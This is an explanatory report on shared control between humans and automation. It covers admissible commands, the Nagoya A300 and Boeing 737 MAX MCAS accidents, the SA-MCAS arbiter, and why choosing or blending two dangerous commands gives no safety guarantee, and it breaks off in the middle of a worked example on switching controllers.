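# Safe control when the human and the automation both give dangerous commands

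## Shared control and what makes a command dangerous

Shared control is the operation of one machine by a person and an automatic controller together. Airliners work this way for much of a flight, as do cars with steering assistance, surgical robots and some powered wheelchairs. The person and the controller are each a *source*, meaning something that issues commands to the machine. When the two sources disagree, the machine cannot carry out both commands in full. Some designs let one source override the other, some average the two commands, and others add a component that picks between them. Most assume that at least one source is commanding something safe, but both can be wrong at once, as when a driver looks at a phone while the car's radar misses a stationary lorry, and neither one brakes. The safe command then has to come from something other than the driver or the controller.

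### Three machines with two sources

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case history by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,000 feet. In a go-around, the aircraft abandons the landing, adds thrust and climbs away. He then engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode. To return to the approach path, he pushed the control wheel forward, which moved the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail, in the nose-down direction. Meanwhile, the autopilot drove the horizontal stabilizer, the larger tail surface in front of the elevator, to its nose-up limit. The two commands opposed each other for about 30 seconds, and the autopilot's overpowered the pilot's because the stabilizer has roughly three times the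 elevator's area. The aircraft later pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

In a car, the human and the automation can both act on the steering wheel. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a motorised wheel. The car held 50 km/h by itself and the drivers could only steer. In one of the two arrangements tested, the driver and the automation steered together by applying torque to the wheel at the same time. In every automated trial, the researchers had the automation steer towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

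Remotely operated robots often combine the commands in software. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, describe an arm whose operator continually sends a target position and orientation for the gripper, while a planning program sends a target of its own. The software blends the two, which means that it takes a weighted average. For the position this is p = (1 − α)p_h + αp_r, where p_h is the operator's target, p_r is the program's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls as the targets move apart, so the operator counts for more when the two disagree. (After the blend comes a safety filter, a component that replaces dangerous commands with safe ones it computes itself.)

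### Taking turns, supervising and acting at once

*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the basic vocabulary to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. Human and computer *share* control if both are active at the same time, and *trade* it if they are active at different times. A third idea, supervisory control, goes back to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan. In that article, a person sets intermediate goals for a distant robot, which reaches each one on its own. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) sorts aircraft designs into the same three forms.

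In the other arrangement that George and colleagues tested, the driver and the automation traded control. If the driver's torque on the wheel exceeded 0.2 newton metres, the automation's *control authority* dropped to zero. Control authority is how strongly, and through which actuators, a source can move the machine. The automation regained it gradually, and only after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. Pilots and autopilots also trade control, often badly. Eraslan and colleagues criticise autopilots that disengage when they become ineffective, because the pilot may then get control back at the worst possible time.

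When a person supervises the automation, the automation moves the actuators. For example, a pilot selects an altitude and the autopilot flies to it. In one of the schemes that Eraslan and colleagues tested, the pilot judges how badly a failure has damaged the aircraft's controls and gives the autopilot two numbers, which it uses to adjust itself. The automation can also supervise the person. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) describes Toyota's Guardian concept, in which the driver steers while an automatic system monitors the surroundings and overrides the driver when it detects immediate danger.

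Simultaneous control can be haptic or input-mixing. In haptic control, the person and the automation push on the same wheel or stick, so the person can feel what the automation is doing and can usually overpower it. In input-mixing control, a computer combines their signals, as on the robot arm, and the person may not feel the automation's input.

Writers disagree about which of these forms count as "shared control". Abbink and colleagues limit the term to simultaneous control and explicitly exclude trading, while Eraslan and colleagues use it for all three forms. The wider usage suits the problem of dangerous commands better because the problem arises in every form. When the human and the automation take turns, the machine carries out whatever the active one commands, and handing over control doesn't help if the other is about to command something just as bad. Under supervisory control,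 the human can set a dangerous goal, and an autopilot with no faults will carry it out precisely.

### From states to dangerous commands

We can define the terms with a simple example. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall at distance d. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s².

The *state* of a machine is the set of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what it does next. The car's state consists of the distance d and the speed v. A *command* is an instruction to the actuators, such as "brake at 5 m/s²" or "hold this speed".

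The *safe set* contains the states in which no harm is occurring, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. This is a weak condition, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s is still in the safe set even though it is certain to crash.

The *recoverable set*, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, excludes such states. It contains only the states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the machine in the safe set forever. For the car, this set follows from the stopping distance. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b), or v²/16 when b = 8. At 20 m/s, the car needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if d ≥ 25 m.

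An *admissible command* keeps the machine in the recoverable set until the next command is due. A *dangerous command* is not admissible in the current state. A command can therefore be dangerous even if it causes no harm while the machine carries it out, because the harm may come seconds later, when it is too late to prevent.

In symbols, the machine obeys

x′ = f(x, u),

where x is the state, x′ its rate of change, and u the command that reaches the actuators, taken from a set U of commands that the actuators can carry out. For the car, x = (d, v), with d′ = −v and v′ = u, where u cannot go below −8 and a stopped car stays stopped. Write S for the safe set and R for the recoverable set. Then:

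- S = {x : d ≥ 0}, which counts a car that comes to rest just touching the wall as safe;
- R = {x : some sequence of commands from U keeps the state in S for all future time}, which for the car is {x : d ≥ v²/16};
- A(x) = {u in U : applying u from state x keeps the state in R until the next command}.

A command u is admissible if it belongs to A(x) and dangerous if it does not.

Designs differ in how they combine the human's command u_h and the automation's command u_a into u. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, add them, so that u = u_h + u_a. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, take the weighted average αu_h + (1 − α)u_a. Whether each command is dangerous depends on what would happen if the machine carried out that command alone.

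A safety requirement can be stricter than recoverability. With the Nagoya accident in mind, Matni and Oishi (2008), in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, computed three nested sets of states for a simplified airliner model. In the smallest set, the aircraft stays within its flight limits even if the pilot works against it with up to a quarter of the normal range of commands. The middle set is for a pilot who does nothing. The largest, which corresponds to the recoverable set, is for a pilot who gives the best command available. The stricter sets can rule out ordinary operation. Matni and Oishi report that allowing for every possible pilot input in a model of an aborted landing would have led to a recommendation never to land.

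### The same command a second later

Suppose that the car receives one command per second. It is 50 metres from the wall when the driver commands it to hold 20 m/s. A second later it is 30 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop, so the command was admissible. The driver repeats the command, and after another second the car is 10 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time. The second command was dangerous even though it was identical to the first and the car had not hit anything when the command expired.

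Braking can also be dangerous if it is too gentle. At 30 metres, braking at 4 m/s² for one second leaves the car at 16 m/s with 12 metres to go, but it needs 16 metres to stop, even at full braking. Any braking below about 5.7 m/s² during that second leaves too little room to stop. Full braking leaves the car at 12 m/s with 14 metres to go, and it then needs 9 metres to stop.

Whether a command is admissible also depends on the time between commands. With a new command every tenth of a second, holding speed is admissible down to 27 metres, because the car covers only 2 metres before the next command can slow it. At exactly 25 metres, full braking is the only admissible command at any update rate. Closer than that, every command is dangerous and A(x) is empty.

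Safety engineers outside control theory also judge a command's danger by its circumstances. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in a design, has analysts list "unsafe control actions", each with both the command and the circumstances that make it unsafe. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving. Another example, which JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025) takes from the method's handbook, is an automatic brake command during a normal takeoff. The hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the maximum speed at which the crew can still abort the takeoff. The crew needs the same command after touchdown.

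At Nagoya, the state that mattered was the stabilizer's position, which the captain did not know, according to the FAA. He took over, could not push the nose down, and decided to go around. This is a standard manoeuvre and would have been safe in a properly trimmed A300. But the stabilizer was at its nose-up limit, so the extra thrust sent the aircraft into a climb that reached a pitch angle of about 53 degrees before it stalled.

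### Four cases

With two sources, each commanding something admissible or something dangerous, four combinations are possible. For the car at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall and with one command per second, they could look like this:

| Case | Driver's command | Automation's command |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | brake at 7 m/s² | brake at 8 m/s² |
| Only the human dangerous | hold speed | brake at 8 m/s² |
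| Only the automation dangerous | brake at 8 m/s² | hold speed |
| Both dangerous | brake at 4 m/s² | hold speed |

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023) set out these four cases in *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?*, a study of the aircraft type that crashed twice after its automation acted on faulty sensor readings. They evaluated their own design on dangerous commands from one source at a time and left the last case, in which both are dangerous, for discussion. Other work has a similar gap. Uzun and Yildiz protect a simulated F-16 against unsafe automation by reducing its assistance, to nothing if necessary, which works because they assume a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft alone. George and colleagues' simulator relied on drivers to correct the automation's dangerous actions, while Toyota's Guardian is meant to intervene when the driver is the source of danger. Each of these approaches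 depends on a competent human or automated system to fall back on. When both commands are dangerous, that fallback is missing, and the rest of this report is about that case.

Disagreement between the human and the automation is a poor indicator of which case the machine is in. Varga and colleagues measure conflict by how much the two commands oppose each other in direction and differ in strength. If the driver and the automation both brake at 4 m/s², both measures are practically zero, even though the car hits the wall. In the table's first row, the commands differ, but either one would be safe.

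Whether a command is in A(x) depends only on the state and the command, so the definition treats an honest mistake and an act of sabotage alike if both command the same braking. Curran and colleagues list broken sensors, abnormal environmental conditions and deliberate tampering as reasons why automation goes wrong. For pilots, they list inexperience, exhaustion and malice, as in the deliberate crash of Germanwings Flight 9525. The cause of a dangerous command does affect how likely it is to coincide with another and how long the two will last.

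Nagoya was arguably a real case of this. The stabilizer was at its nose-up limit when an automatic stall protection added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain's go-around then added more thrust. The remedy was probably to move the stabilizer back towards neutral, but the autopilot was disengaged by then and no longer moving it, and the captain used the trim control only briefly.

It is harder to say whether the aircraft was still recoverable at that point, which determines whether a different design could have helped. When the car is less than 25 metres from the wall, any command from the driver or the automation is dangerous, and no design can help. At 30 metres, full braking would still stop the car, and the only problem is that neither the driver nor the automation commands it.

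## The Boeing 737 MAX and an arbiter that chooses between pilot and automation

Curran and colleagues drew up their four cases for one aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its pilots share control of pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon, with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing then rewrote the software to favour the pilot. The researchers thought this was the opposite mistake and proposed an *arbiter*, a component that decides which source's command reaches the machine. Their arbiter handles a faulty sensor well. It helps much less when the pilot is also wrong, because it can only withhold the automation's command and let the pilot's stand.

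### The original MCAS

MCAS responds to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to roughly 17 degrees. Beyond that, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the aircraft drops. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that at high angles of attack these engines made the control column lighter to pull than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabilizer in the nose-down direction so that a pilot who keeps pulling feels a heavier column.

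The original version of MCAS ran only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them. If the reading exceeded a threshold that varied with airspeed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. A single command could move it up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took just over nine seconds. At high speed, where the stabilizer has more effect, the limit was 0.6 degrees, according to *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024).

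Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, another nose-down command followed five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer further nose-down from its current position. If a pilot undid 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, after three rounds the stabilizer would be 3 degrees further nose-down than at the start, and the pilot's own corrections would have triggered the second and third commands.

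The pilots could also stop MCAS altogether with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, but they then had to turn the stabilizer with a hand-cranked wheel. The 2024 paper states that the original design had no such switch, but the FAA describes the switches and reports that a crew used them successfully. MCAS had priority because it kept reactivating and because the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' elevator, as at Nagoya, but it did not lock the pilots out.

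### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Before Lion Air flight 610, mechanics had fitted the aircraft with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so its readings were about 15 degrees too high. The same aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, and the crew used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. The FAA at first concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures.

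According to Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, the next crew apparently made no attempt to disable the system. Curran and colleagues report that the pilot held the aircraft at around 5,250 feet for about seven minutes and recovered from 21 consecutive nose-down commands. He then handed over to the co-pilot, who could not hold the altitude. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

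Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. On this flight, the sensor's output jumped to a false value instead of being too high by a constant amount. The crew did use the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor, but the air pressed so hard on the stabilizer that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. After the electric trim came back on, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

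Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. The Ethiopian investigators identified MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause, in a report quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American accident investigators objected in December 2022 that the report gave too little attention to human performance. A month later they published further comments raising concerns about several of the report's findings (NTSB, 2023).

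The design required a lot of the pilots. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Curran and colleagues also calculate how fast pilots would have to turn the trim wheel by hand to keep up with MCAS. Each degree of stabilizer movement requires 18 turns, so undoing a full 2.5-degree command takes 45. In their model MCAS acts again after 11 seconds, so pilots would have to make about 4.1 turns per second, which Curran and colleagues consider impractical for more than a few seconds. Pilots who still had the electric switches didn't need to crank, but each correction they made reset MCAS.

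Of the four cases, both flights began in the one where only the automation is dangerous. If the aircraft had followed only the pilots' commands, it would presumably have kept climbing. The later minutes are harder to classify. The FAA found that repeated MCAS commands left the stabilizer so far out of position that the crews could not counter it with the elevator alone. By then, pulling on the column was the right response but too weak, like braking too gently in front of the wall. One source's dangerous commands can therefore bring the machine into a state where the other's ordinary response is dangerous too, even if that response hasn't changed.

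### The revised MCAS

The FAA cleared a new version of MCAS in November 2020. It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Otherwise, it uses the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and the value it last selected. Each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, it can make only one nose-down command, of at most 2.5 degrees, and it can't act again until the angle falls well below the threshold. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control of pitch with the column alone.

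MCAS can use two sensors in two ways. It can act when either sensor reads high, or only when both do. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that the right choice depends on whether a false activation or a missed one is worse. Suppose each sensor wrongly reads high on one flight in a thousand, wrongly reads low on one in a thousand of the flights that need MCAS, and fails independently of the other. If MCAS acts when either sensor reads high, it acts falsely on about two flights in a thousand but misses only one real need in a million. If it acts only when both read high, it acts falsely on only one flight in a million but misses about two real needs in a thousand. The revised MCAS broadly follows the second approach. It can detect that one of the sensors is wrong but not which one, so it uses neither. Bergstra and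 Burgess recommended a third sensor, which would allow a majority vote.

Curran and colleagues see the two versions of MCAS as fixed priority rules. The original gave priority to the automation, and failed when the sensor was wrong, while the revised version gives it to the pilot. To show that the revised version fails when the pilot is wrong, they simulated 180 take-offs in which the pilot pulled the nose up far enough to stall. The pilot aimed for a pitch of 25 to 50 degrees, at one of six climb speeds, and started the pull between 80 and 160 seconds into the flight. All 180 aircraft with the revised MCAS stalled and crashed. In a preliminary comparison, the original MCAS had saved an aircraft from this kind of stall because it could move the stabilizer repeatedly.

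Whether this counts against Boeing's revision depends on what MCAS is for. The FAA describes it as a way to give the column the required feel, and reports that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the regulations with and without it. Bergstra and Burgess thought it very plausible that MCAS was never meant to prevent stalls, but noted that other writers disagree. If they are right, the 180 crashes show a pilot overriding a system that was not designed to stop him. Even so, a rule that always gives the pilot priority offers no protection against the pilot's own dangerous commands.

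### How SA-MCAS decides

The researchers call their version semi-autonomous MCAS (SA-MCAS). Its arbiter checks the sensors first and lets the automation act only on readings that pass. Neither the pilot nor the automation has automatic priority.

The 2023 arbiter checks sensor readings against statistical predictions. The researchers simulated 1,158 normal flights and looked for pairs of closely correlated measurements, such as altitude and air pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs. They used part of this data to fit straight-line formulas that predict one measurement from another. In flight, the arbiter predicts the pitch from the change in altitude, then the angle of attack from the pitch. If a measured value is too far from its prediction, the arbiter flags the pair and uses other pairs to find out which sensor is at fault.

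In the 2024 version a *synthetic air data system* replaces these formulas. Such a system calculates what a sensor should be reading from other measurements, without using that sensor itself. Boeing's 787 has one and the 737 MAX does not. The 2024 algorithm has four steps:

1. It collects the measurements of the left and right air data units, the computers that gather the readings from each side of the aircraft.
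2. It estimates each quantity in two ways. For the angle of attack, one estimate comes from the geometry of the aircraft's motion through the air, and the other from a model of its flight, using lift, airspeed relative to the speed of sound, and altitude. If the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε, the algorithm keeps the first of them. Otherwise it has no estimate for that quantity. This is the internal consistency check.
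3. It compares the left sensor's reading with the estimate and keeps the reading if the difference is less than ε. If the left reading fails, it tries the right one. It drops any reading that fails. This is the external consistency check.
4. It tests whether the readings it has kept indicate a stall or an approaching stall. If they do, SA-MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down.

The following figures are invented, with a tolerance of 1 degree and a stall at 17 degrees, but the results follow from the algorithm.

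| True angle | Left sensor | Right sensor | Two estimates | Reading kept | Automation's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 20° | 5.2° | 4.8° and 5.1° | 5.2° | none |
| 5° | 20° | 20° | 4.8° and 5.1° | none | none |
| 19° | 19.2° | 19.1° | 18.8° and 19.1° | 19.2° | nose down |
| 19° | 19.2° | 19.1° | 18.8° and 12° | none | none |
| 19° | 5° | 5° | 18.8° and 19.1° | none | none |

SA-MCAS responds correctly in the first row, which resembles Lion Air 610, and in the second, where both sensors are wrong in the same way. Boeing's revised MCAS would miss that second fault because the sensors agree, but it would then move the stabilizer only once and within limits. In the third row, the stall is real and SA-MCAS acts.

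In the last two rows, the aircraft is stalling and the automation does nothing. In one, both sensors are correct but the estimates disagree, so the algorithm can't use them to check the sensors. In the other, both sensors are wrong and the estimates indicate a stall, but the algorithm uses estimates only to accept or reject sensor readings.

Curran and colleagues considered continuing with the last good reading, or extrapolating from it, but decided that the results could be unpredictable if the fault lasted. Dropping the reading is more predictable, because MCAS makes no choice without data. They also set the tolerance tightly, accepting that SA-MCAS will sometimes stay inactive when it should act. That preference is reasonable, because false activations of MCAS had killed 346 people.

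The algorithm takes only sensor readings as input and outputs whether the automation acts. The arbiter does not check whether the pilot's pull on the column is safe, and it infers that something is wrong only when a valid reading indicates a stall. When no valid reading remains, the pilot's command stands, whatever it is. The algorithm therefore keeps the pilot's command by default and decides whether to add the automation's, although the paper presents SA-MCAS as a choice between the two.

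### What the simulations found

Both evaluations used scripts as simulated pilots. The researchers based the scripts on aircraft manuals and ran them in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. They reconstructed Boeing's two versions of MCAS from public documents. As a check, they simulated Lion Air 610 with a 15-degree sensor error, and the simulated flight path came close to the recorded one. Their version of the original MCAS differs from the FAA's account in at least one way. It repeats on an 11-second timer for as long as the sensor reading stays high, while the real one repeated after the pilot released the trim switch.

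The two evaluations tested different arbiters on different tasks, so their results do not add up to a single score. In 2023 the statistical arbiter gave the correct command in every simulated sensor fault. The researchers then gave it the 180 pilot-induced stalls that had all ended in crashes under the revised MCAS. It recovered 68 of them, or 38%. Nearly everything depended on when the pilot started to pull up:

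| Start of the pull-up | Flights recovered |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 0 of 36 |
| 100 seconds | 5 of 36 |
| 120 seconds | 14 of 36 |
| 140 seconds | 21 of 36 |
| 160 seconds | 28 of 36 |

Curran and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to altitude, since an aircraft that has climbed for longer has further to fall. They add that some of the steepest stalls may have been unrecoverable from the start, and that MCAS could not stop the pilot from pulling on the elevator. A system with more control over the aircraft could have saved only those still inside the recoverable set. Curran and colleagues do not report how many of the 112 crashed aircraft were inside it.

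In 2024 the researchers looked for the point at which each version of MCAS starts to fail. They injected three kinds of sensor error: a sudden jump to a false value, a constant offset and a gradual drift. They also varied how steeply the pilot pulled up and how long he took to react.

| Limit of recovery | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False constant reading, pilot reacts after 5 s | 17° | no failure | no failure |
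| Constant offset, pilot reacts after 5 s | 13.9° | no failure | no failure |
| Reaction time to a false activation | 2.8 s | no failure | no failure |
| Pitch of a pilot-induced stall, pilot reacts after 5 s | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Reaction time after a stall at 50° pitch | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

The original's limit of 2.8 seconds is shorter than the three-second reaction time that Boeing had assumed, so a pilot who reacted in exactly three seconds would still have lost the simulated aircraft. The duration of the fault also mattered. With an 18-degree error and a pilot who reacted after five seconds, the flight became unrecoverable once the error had lasted about 40 seconds, long enough for a third activation.

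SA-MCAS handled every sensor error in the tests, but so did Boeing's revised version, because the researchers put errors into only one of the two sensors at a time, and comparing the sensors is enough to catch those. They say SA-MCAS can also cope when both sensors are wrong. The algorithm supports this as long as its estimates are sound, but the estimates rely on other sensors, which may also have errors. The researchers did not test combinations of errors, arguing that the larger error would dominate in practice.

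After a stall at 50 degrees of pitch, SA-MCAS gave the pilot 5.6 seconds to react, about 44% longer than the 3.9 seconds under the revised version. FAA training material treats reaction times of four seconds as common, so the difference could well matter. But it comes entirely from allowing repeated activation again, and the stall results for SA-MCAS are identical to those for the original version. The arbiter makes repeated activation tolerable by screening out false readings.

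The pilot in the 2024 stall test also differs from a pilot who persists in a dangerous command. He causes the stall, and a few seconds later he lowers the nose to gain speed, raises it again and trims the aircraft. The test measures how late he can start this recovery. The pilot is dangerous at first and then becomes the safe source of commands, with MCAS helping until then. The 2023 study mentions no recovery by the pilot in its 180 stalls, which may partly explain why SA-MCAS did so much worse there.

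### The missing test

In 2023 Curran and colleagues acknowledged that SA-MCAS works only if at least one of the pilot and MCAS is giving a safe command. For the untested case in which neither is, they suggested several remedies, drawing on earlier work in simpler domains.

When the pilot and MCAS both give dangerous commands, one option is to map all the states a machine can reach and permit only the paths that are guaranteed to be safe. The SA-MCAS paper considers this intractable for an aircraft because there are too many states. A looser variant maps only the most important parts of the state space and prefers the paths with the highest probability of safe operation, which gives up the guarantee. For SA-MCAS, the paper proposes choosing some safe states in advance, such as a holding pattern, where the aircraft could wait while the arbiter decides what to do. Software would help by reconstructing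 the most likely correct version of the faulty sensor data. The paper calls this a last resort, undesirable whenever the pilot or MCAS can supply a safe command directly.

The reconstruction would help only with the automation's bad data. If it succeeds, the pilot is still dangerous, and SA-MCAS lost 112 of 180 simulated flights in which only the pilot was dangerous. MCAS can only lower the nose, so waiting in a holding pattern would require another system to fly the aircraft there and keep it there, against the pilot's commands if necessary.

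The 2024 paper drops the passage and no longer mentions the case in which both commands are dangerous. Its discussion of limitations covers pilots who react too slowly, which giving MCAS more control authority might fix, and the difficulty of regaining passengers' trust. The paper doesn't report a test of SA-MCAS with two dangerous commands, and no later study appears to have done one either.

The researchers' simulator could run this test, since it can inject a false reading and script a dangerous pilot in the same flight. In one version, the pilot would push the nose down while a faulty sensor reads high. SA-MCAS should reject the reading and withhold its own nose-down command, as designed. But the dive would continue because, as the 2023 study acknowledges, MCAS cannot detect a dangerous dive. In another version, the pilot would pull up into a stall while both sensors are stuck at a low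 value. This case is the last row of the table of invented readings. The algorithm drops both readings, the automation issues no command, and the pilot keeps pulling up.

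## Why choosing or blending gives no guarantee when both commands are dangerous

When the pilot and MCAS both give dangerous commands, SA-MCAS has no safe command to pass on. A more sophisticated arbiter would have the same problem, because choosing can only produce one of the two commands and blending can only produce commands between them. The safe command may lie elsewhere.

### Choosing one of the two

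An arbiter that chooses is a rule g that takes the state and both commands and returns one of the commands:

u = g(x, u_h, u_a), where u is either u_h or u_a.

If neither u_h nor u_a is in A(x), the set of admissible commands, then u is not in A(x) either, regardless of how g works. Better sensors or a better model of the driver may reveal that both commands are dangerous, but they don't provide a third command.

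When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is exactly 25 metres from the wall, full braking at 8 m/s² is the only admissible command. The driver commands an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the automation commands −2, which is gentle braking. Even if the arbiter has perfect information, choosing either command leaves the car unable to stop in time. After one second of the automation's command, the car is travelling at 18 m/s with 6 metres left and needs about 20 metres to stop. After one second of the driver's command, it is travelling at 21 m/s with 4.5 metres left and needs almost 28.

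The choice still affects how bad the crash is. If both commands stay the same, the car hits the wall at 17.3 m/s under the automation's command and at 21.2 m/s under the driver's, a difference that could matter a great deal to the people inside.

An arbiter can also sometimes keep the machine out of such a position. Braking at 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, so an arbiter that followed the automation from at least that far away would have prevented the crash. From any closer, following the automation only delays the crash, and the driver or the automation has to brake harder in time to prevent it.

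### Discarding both

An arbiter that detects that both commands are dangerous might discard them. But this has the same effect as commanding an acceleration of 0 m/s², which is also dangerous here. The car continues at 20 m/s (ignoring friction) and hits the wall at a higher speed than it would have under the automation's command.

Some designs send zero deliberately. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, had 20 people fly a simulated lunar lander with two throttles, one for the main engine and one for rotation. Their arbiter follows three rules:

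1. If the lander is too close to an obstacle, use the automation's command.
2. Otherwise, use the human's command if it points in broadly the same direction as the automation's (mathematically, if the inner product of the two is not negative).
3. Otherwise, send zero.

A zero command turns the engines off, so the lander falls. A short fall is harmless if the lander is high and slow enough, and the arbiter sends zero only when it classifies the lander as clear of obstacles. Near an obstacle, the lander's safety depends entirely on the automation's command.

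Whether a zero command is safe depends partly on what it controls. A speed command of zero stops a wheeled robot, but an acceleration or throttle command of zero lets a machine keep moving or fall.

### Blending

For the car, the weighted average αu_h + (1 − α)u_a equals 3α − 2, which runs from −2 to +1 as α goes from 0 to 1, so no weight brings it close to −8. Switching rapidly between the two commands does no better, because the car responds roughly as it would to an average of them.

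Adding the commands, as Uzun and Yildiz do, can produce values outside that range. If the driver and the automation each brake at 4 m/s², either command alone would be dangerous, but the sum is full braking. Here, though, the sum is only −1 m/s². The table shows, for each command, how fast the car hits the wall if that command continues.

| What reaches the brakes and engine | Acceleration | Speed at the wall |
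|---|---|---|
| Driver's command | +1 m/s² | 21.2 m/s |
| Neither command | 0 | 20 m/s |
| Average with equal weights | −0.5 m/s² | 19.4 m/s |
| Sum of the two commands | −1 m/s² | 18.7 m/s |
| Automation's command | −2 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |
| Full braking | −8 m/s² | 0 |

Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the middle of a road, and a car must steer at least 6 degrees to either side to miss it, but no more than 14 to stay on the road. If the driver steers 10 degrees left and the automation 10 degrees right, both commands are safe, but their average is straight ahead, into the lorry. If the driver steers 20 degrees left and the automation goes straight on, both are dangerous, but their average of 10 degrees left happens to be safe.

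| Driver's weight | Two safe commands (10° left, 10° right) | Two dangerous commands (20° left, straight on) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8° right: safe | 2° left: hits the lorry |
| 0.5 | straight on: hits the lorry | 10° left: safe |
| 0.9 | 8° left: safe | 18° left: leaves the road |

No fixed weight works for both pairs. The safe commands need a weight of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and the dangerous ones need a weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

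A set is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If A(x) is convex, any blend of two admissible commands is admissible. An obstacle that the car can pass on either side splits A(x) into two separate parts, so A(x) is no longer convex, and a blend of a command from each part can be inadmissible. Guler and colleagues give this reason for putting a safety filter after the blend on their robot arm. When both commands are dangerous, a blend is admissible only if the line between them crosses A(x) and the weight places the blend inside A(x).

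*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes why the blending weights are hard for a designer to choose. Suppose the operator and the automation each pick a safe path, but on different sides of an obstacle. If the weights are similar, the blended path is unsafe. If the automation's weight is much larger, it overrides the operator's safe choice. If the operator's weight is much larger, the operator gets no help. When the operator's path is unsafe, the automation's weight has to be much larger, so the designer has to add logic that recognises the operator's mistake.

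In practice, the weight is often set by rule of thumb. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) blends an operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program, using a fixed weight of 0.5 that the researchers chose heuristically. If the operator commands 1 m/s toward a wall and the program commands a stop, the blend still drives the robot toward the wall at 0.5 m/s, although the paper describes the blended velocities as safe.

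To find a weight that works in each situation, an arbiter would have to know which steering angles are admissible, and if it knows that, it can steer at one of them directly. In the example with the wall, it would need a weight of −2 for the driver and 3 for the automation, since −2 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −8. The result is not an average of the two commands, because one weight is negative. The arbiter is computing its own command, as a safety filter does, and the two original commands contribute nothing useful.

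### Switching between two unsafe controllers

Two controllers that are each unsafe if left in charge can still be safe when an arbiter switches between them, an exception that at first seems to contradict the argument about choosing.

Suppose a machine's state consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, which should both stay near zero. Under controller 1, x′ = diag(1, −3)x, which means x1′ = x1 and x2′ = −3x2, so x1 grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second while x2 shrinks. Under controller 2, x′ = diag(−3, 1)x, so x1 shrinks and x2 grows. If either controller stays in charge, one of the numbers generally grows without limit.

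Now let an arbiter always pick the controller that shrinks whichever number is larger in size. Let V = x1² + x2², the squared distance from zero. When |x1| ≥ |x2|, the arbiter picks controller 2, and

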